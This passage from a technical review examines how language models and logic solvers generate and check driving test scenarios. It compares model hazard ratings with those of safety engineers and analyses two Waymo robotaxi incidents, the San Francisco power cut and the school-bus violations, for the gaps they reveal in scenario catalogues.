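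The type checker rejected 111 first drafts. Three of these led to valid scenarios when the researchers ran them unchanged, and 15 did after repair. The checker therefore helped, but most failures came later. The solver could not satisfy a condition about the road in 408 of the 543 invalid attempts that reached it. Typically, the model had required a vehicle crossing from a side street to be on the automated car's road from the start. Such a condition passes the type checker even though it contradicts the scene it is meant to describe.

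The language models account for only part of the low success rate, because some situations are hard for the solver. When the researchers wrote the specifications themselves, about 70% of attempts at cut-ins and braking were valid, but on the same kind of data only 13% of attempts at turning conflicts and 15% of attempts at crossing conflicts were.

The researchers also had the models write optimisation code directly, without a specification. This produced 100 valid scenarios from 698 attempts, or 124 with a different optimisation step. In the comparison they had chosen in advance, the success rate was 4 percentage points higher with specifications (95% interval −8 to 14), so specifications may not improve it at all.

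The systems measured different things:

| | Hodge and colleagues | Chat2Scenic | Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | No share given | 76% ran; 58% overall accuracy | 22% |
| Physically possible | No share given | No separate figure | Edited paths obey limits on acceleration and turning |
| Inside the ODD | No share given; some had too many obstacles | No ODD used | No ODD used; the threatening vehicle must stay on the road |
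| New | No share given | Not measured; people supplied the descriptions | Danger must be absent from the original scene; people supplied the types |
| Checked by | Format checker, second model and simulator | Simulator and human evaluation | Separate programs that the researchers wrote |

None of these tests shows how many scenes were missing from an existing catalogue. Hodge and colleagues' framework prompts the model for something different, but the model may still repeat earlier output. A logic solver offers a firmer guarantee, because the method Putze and colleagues describe forbids each solution once the solver has returned it. The next scenario may still differ by only a few centimetres, so they also measure the distance between the vehicles' paths. The same measure could reveal near-duplicates from a language model, but only among scenarios with the same road and vehicles.

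### Errors that a checker accepts

Most checkers test the form of a scenario more reliably than its meaning. *AgentDrive* (2026) compares each draft with a fixed data format and retries if the draft does not fit. In *Traffic Scenario Orchestration from Language via Constraint Satisfaction* (2026), a solver has to satisfy the constraints that the language model writes. If those constraints are wrong, the solver can produce a scenario that satisfies all of them but does not match the request.

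*SMc2f* (Chen and Greer, 2026) reports an error of this kind in a related task, where a model writes code to search driving logs for a described event. Without examples, models often swap the subject and object of a spatial relation, so a search for a lorry in front of a car finds cars in front of lorries. Both arrangements are possible and legal, so a traffic-rule checker would accept either. Chen and Greer reduce such errors by giving the model similar examples whose code has already passed a test.

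A second language model can check whether the scenario's content matches the request. In *AnchorDrive* (2026), one model plans the vehicles' movements and another approves each step or returns the reasons for rejecting it. DriveCombo averages the quality scores of three models. These checks are more flexible than a fixed format, but models trained on similar texts may misinterpret a traffic rule in the same way.

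A person can write the specification instead. In *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC*, Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues (2026) start from a formal description, such as one of a car that begins 10 to 20 m behind another and ends ahead of it in the same lane. A logic solver finds a sequence of manoeuvres, a motion planner turns it into drivable paths, and a monitor verifies the result. The process takes minutes and uses no language model, but someone first has to think of the scenario and write it in the required notation.

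A checker can also reject scenarios it should accept. With the researchers' own specifications, Zeng and colleagues' monitor accepted 204 scenarios, of which 203 passed the independent checks, but it rejected 81 others that also passed them. Losing these matters little for a test run, because the model can produce more, but the rejected scenes need to be reviewed if the goal is a complete catalogue.

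If engineers used the German motorway ontology to check a language model's proposed scenes, it could correctly reject a change into a lane that does not exist. But it would also reject a broken-down van on the hard shoulder, because it gives vehicles no positions there. The checker should therefore distinguish scenes that contradict a rule from scenes for which the ontology has no term. An engineer could then decide whether to add the missing term, so the model's unusual proposals would help engineers find gaps in the ontology.

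### Comparisons with human experts

*Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that researchers often judged generated scenarios by looking at them, and that few used human experts as a baseline. Hodge and colleagues, Zeng and colleagues, and Chat2Scenic do not compare their scenarios with a catalogue that experts produced for the same system. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) comes closer by comparing its reconstructions of 100 crashes with human-made references. However, because the crashes were already known, this comparison does not test whether a model can produce scenarios that experts missed.

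The most direct comparison with experts is in hazard analysis, the task for which engineers compiled the scenes for the unmanned truck. For *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 industrial analyses by certified safety engineers, all of unintended vehicle acceleration. Nine models, including GPT-5.5, received a traffic scene and three similar worked examples. They had to describe the hazard and rate the risk under ISO 26262.

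The models named the people at risk almost as the experts did, with most scores above 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best score was only 0.20 for the chain of events leading to the hazard. Another language model gave these scores, which agreed closely with engineers' ratings on a sample of 180 outputs.

The models also rated risk poorly. The best one scored 0.261 on macro-F1, which combines missed and false classifications and gives every safety level equal weight. Across all nine models, 14.9% of the hazards that experts had rated ASIL A to C were rated QM, meaning that no special safety measures are necessary. When the researchers asked the models to write out their reasoning first, this share rose to 41.0%. The two engineers who reviewed each case had agreed on about 90% of the annotations before a senior colleague settled the rest.

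These results support using models to suggest hazards, but not to decide which ones to exclude. A reviewer loses a few minutes on a superfluous suggestion, whereas a wrong QM rating can remove a safety requirement. Nobody has yet given the same ODD to a model and a team of experts separately and counted the hazards that only one of them found. Such a comparison would show whether a model can replace the second team that would otherwise check the first team's list.

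### Breadth without a record

The strongest argument for language models is the breadth of their knowledge. Koopman and Fratrik's list reflected what two engineers had encountered around Pittsburgh, while a model's training text describes roads and customs in many countries. Models are also fast. Chat2Scenic needed an average of 222 seconds per scenario, so all 123 scenarios would take less than eight hours on one machine. A developer who changes the ODD can generate a new set overnight, and Hodge and colleagues' framework does so without sending confidential data to another company.

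But a model can invent a rule or apply one from the wrong country. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) includes fabricated and misapplied safety standards among the hazards of its own analysis tool, although this list does not show how often they occur. If the model had to cite the exact paragraph it relied on, a program could check that the paragraph exists, but a person would still have to decide whether it applies to the scene.

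A broadly trained model does not necessarily produce varied output either. Hodge and colleagues' model often arranged obstacles in circles, diamonds and lines, and their spatial maps show that it covered less of the space than random placement did. They observe that small models can get stuck on a few themes. *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (2025) finds that systems based on crash reports and regulations often overemphasise rare cases and neglect ordinary driving. A catalogue from such a system could contain many variations of a child running out from behind a van but very few uneventful lane changes, which a car also has to handle.

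The hardest problem for a safety argument is that a language model's output includes no reason for leaving a scene out. The database for the unmanned truck at least recorded how many events each rule removed, whereas a model prompted for four edge cases returns four, with no list of those it left out. If an engineer later asks why a scene is missing, the model will generate a plausible answer, but that answer is not a record of how it produced the original four.

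Running the model again may also give a different result. Zeng and colleagues compared pairs of drafts for the same description and traffic scene. In 52 of the 75 pairs with at least one valid draft, the other draft was invalid. Developers should therefore store the model version, the instructions, every draft and the checker's reason for each rejection. A reviewer could then dispute the rejections, but would still have no record of the scenes the model never generated.

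## When real roads depart from the expected scenes: two robotaxi incidents

However carefully engineers compile a catalogue, a driverless service will eventually meet traffic that its developers did not expect. An incident on the road can reveal one of three kinds of gap, and each needs a different repair:

| Gap | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Missing entry | The catalogue has no term for a parade float | Add the term and generate scenes with it |
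| Failed entry | The catalogue includes a stopped school bus, but the car drives past it | Correct the vehicle and find out why the tests did not reveal the fault |
| Missing combination | The catalogue includes every element, but not together or in such numbers | Add the combination and the conditions that produce it |

An outsider often cannot tell a missing entry from a failed one, because the car may behave the same way in both cases. Waymo has explained how it designed its cars to respond to school buses and unlit traffic signals, but this does not reveal which scenes it tested.

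### The power cut of 20 December 2025

Fortune (2025) reported that, on a Saturday before Christmas, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic signals went dark. Videos showed Waymo cars stopped at intersections, some in the middle, while other drivers swerved around them.

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a car may also request confirmation from a remote worker that it can go. The company introduced these checks as a precaution in its early deployment. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed.

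Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The city's account is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together they give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Waymo detects the first signal failures |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
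| About 3 p.m. | Waymo's own facilities have lost power, and it begins recalling cars |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal |
| 5:14 p.m. | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which a stopped Waymo car delays by 40 minutes |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives the most reports of problems with automated vehicles |

The backlog probably does not explain the car at the substation, which was in the way more than two hours before requests surged. Suspending the service did not solve the problem immediately (last row), because the cars still had to park or drive back to a depot.

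Waymo counted 829 of its cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports at least 63 manual retrievals and more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the second figure appears to confuse stops with cars. The number of stops doesn't measure how often the cars failed at dark signals because, according to Waymo, it also includes stops caused by congestion and other drivers.

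The city identified 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a Waymo car blocked public transport. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, most of it on hold. SFMTA considers the incident count too low, because staff put emergency work before record-keeping. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city's records show at least four such incidents.

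### One dark signal and hundreds of cars

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points out that a broken traffic light should be a routine problem for a self-driving car. Waymo's cars crossed thousands of them during the power cut. The incident therefore mainly shows that the expected scenes did not combine many dark signals with many automated cars and a limited number of people to respond to the cars.

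Delays build abruptly once cars request help faster than remote staff can answer. Suppose staff can answer 20 requests a minute. If 15 cars a minute request help, they get prompt answers. If 30 do, the queue grows by ten every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another 15 minutes. A test with one car at one dark signal would not reveal this problem, because a single car always gets a prompt answer.

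The events in this combination were also not independent. The power cut darkened the signals, shut down Waymo's facilities and, Axios reports, disrupted mobile phone networks. It also led to about 40% more calls than usual to the city's emergency dispatchers. Treating these events as independent would greatly understate the chance of their coinciding, as it would for heavy rain and an overlooked person in the analysis of the unmanned truck.

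Robotaxis also blocked one another. Stanford CIS, a law school centre, notes that staff may have to free particular cars before others, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. A catalogue of scenes around a single automated vehicle cannot represent this problem.

Waymo called the outage "a novel challenge", and had said earlier that its confirmation checks worked in smaller outages. San Francisco replied that widespread power cuts and earthquakes will happen, however companies describe them. The city also described an earlier warning, an emergency on 8 June 2025 in which dispatchers had to call the hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without an effective response. Koopman, co-author of the list of unusual road events, said in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* that the number of stopped cars had overwhelmed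 the company's capacity to respond.

The city has the stronger case on whether the event was foreseeable. Waymo knew that its cars sometimes sent requests for help at dark signals and that signals can fail at the same time. Even without predicting a fire at this particular substation, it could have calculated how many requests its staff could handle.

### Cars that stopped for a school bus and drove on

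American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped while children get on or off. Many buses extend a stop sign on an arm. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus. It passed in front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and then turned left around it. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the agency opened its investigation after a media report of this incident. In its opening notice, the agency said earlier incidents of the same kind were likely, since the cars were covering about two million miles a week.

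Waymo filed a recall on 10 December. It explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars are designed not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release that most cars received in mid-September changed how they predict other road users' behaviour. A car waiting for a school bus could then determine that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the path.

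The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus but drove on before the stop arm had retracted. The company linked 12 citations to the fault but no collisions. By 17 November it had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that staying stopped for a bus takes precedence over keeping out of the way.

The designers had already taken school buses into account, so this was a failure to handle a known type of scene. The rules to wait for the bus and to avoid obstructing it conflicted only after the prediction software changed. Developers therefore need to repeat their school-bus tests after every release, including those that do not change how the car handles buses.

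The scenario also has to continue until the bus retracts its arm, because a test that ends when the car stops in front of the bus would pass a car that then drives on while the arm is still out.

The recall may not explain every violation. Education Week (2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025, although Reuters gives six. Any that occurred before the September release must have had another cause.

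### Violations after the update

Austin's school district had documented 24 violations by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News, and said the violations had continued after the update. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, described one of them in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

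On 12 January an empty Waymo car approached a school bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. It then prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

Here the car had stopped correctly, but it started moving again because a person helping remotely gave it a wrong answer. In San Francisco, the answers had come too late. A catalogue of scenes based on the assumption that remote help is always prompt and correct includes neither event.

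Waymo defended its record by citing 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human benchmarks, and reported "material improvement" since the update. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman objects that the company was choosing to keep exposing schoolchildren to avoidable danger. Both claims can be true, because a fleet can injure fewer pedestrians overall and still handle one kind of scene badly. The overall average is weak evidence about school buses, which the cars meet on only a small part of their journeys.

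On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced a new investigation of 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the update was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified occurred after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

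The update did not end the violations, and these figures do not show whether it made them rarer. To tell, one would need to know how many violations occurred and how many stopped buses the cars met, both before and after the update. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how often each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. The absence of citations is encouraging but incomplete evidence, because a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it, and schools close for the summer.

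### Returning an event to the catalogue

Engineers who add an incident to a knowledge base first have to decide what the existing model could not express. The two cases might lead to these changes in an ontology:

| Change | Power cut | School bus |
|---|---|---|
| New entity | An outage across an area; a queue for remote help | The stage of boarding; a wrong answer from remote help |
| New rule | Signals, depots and phone networks in the area can fail together | Stay stopped until the bus retracts its arm, even when in its way |
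| New combination | Many automated cars, dark signals and slow answers | Extended stop arm and a car that predicts the bus is about to leave |

They should then keep the exact event as a test for future software and vary its features to generate related scenes. For the school bus, a small model might have four attributes:

- **Approach:** from behind, from ahead, or from a side street on the left or right.
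- **Boarding:** about to begin, under way or ending.
- **Other drivers:** absent, waiting or passing the bus.
- **Remote help:** not requested, correct, late or wrong.

This gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 144 scenarios. Adding only the Atlanta incident would cover one of them and miss the Austin case, in which the car came from ahead, other drivers were passing and the remote answer was wrong. Pairwise tests might also miss the Austin combination, which is another reason to keep the original incidents. The investigators generalised in a similar way, starting from the Atlanta video but asking Waymo about buses preparing to load or unload, doing so or finishing, and about any bus with its stop arm extended.

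Waymo's changes after the power cut are more closely tied to the original event. The company can now mark an area as having a blackout, so that cars there ask for less help at dark signals. An alert also warns staff when requests about failed signals suddenly increase. But if an earthquake blocked streets with rubble and left the signals working, hundreds of cars could ask for help without triggering that alert. An alert based on total waiting time would work in both cases. Waymo also has incident managers on duty around the clock who can respond to other emergencies.

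Police officers also had to direct traffic at some intersections during the power cut. In November 2026 Waymo recalled its cars over manual traffic control. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a car had followed an officer's directions and then collided after something briefly obstructed the officer. The report does not link this to the power cut. But engineers would have arrived at a similar test if they had added an officer to the dark-signal scene, and then a van that hides the officer.

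A company can also respond by narrowing the operational design domain. Waymo restricted freeway driving after an earlier recall in 2026 because, according to NHTSA, its cars could enter a closed construction zone and continue at speed. Eleven more incidents in closed lanes followed between 1 October and 9 November. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, also describes a car that drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. Staying off freeways removes the danger for now, but before the cars return, developers need to test how they handle lanes closed by police vehicles as well as by roadworks.

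### What companies have to report

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. After a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told the agency the same day and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA. The order is less useful for finding gaps that have not yet caused a crash. In its letter about school buses, the agency requests video of incidents that did not have to be reported under the order, including potential violations of traffic law.

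The letter also requests most of what an engineer would need to reconstruct a scene: the software version, the location, any request for remote help, whether the car was within its design domain, and the cause of its behaviour. A recall report adds the manufacturer's description of the defect and the remedy. In the school-bus case, that description revealed the conflict between two driving rules, which outsiders could not have identified from a video.

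California requires companies to report stops of at least two minutes in which a car cannot proceed without outside help, even if there is no crash. Waymo treats these data as confidential, but it voluntarily released the totals for the power cut. SFMTA wants the regulator to publish the number, duration and location of such stops so that cities can plan for emergencies in which stopped cars block ambulances or evacuation routes. It also wants companies to prepare emergency plans that match the size of their fleets and to test those plans with local agencies.
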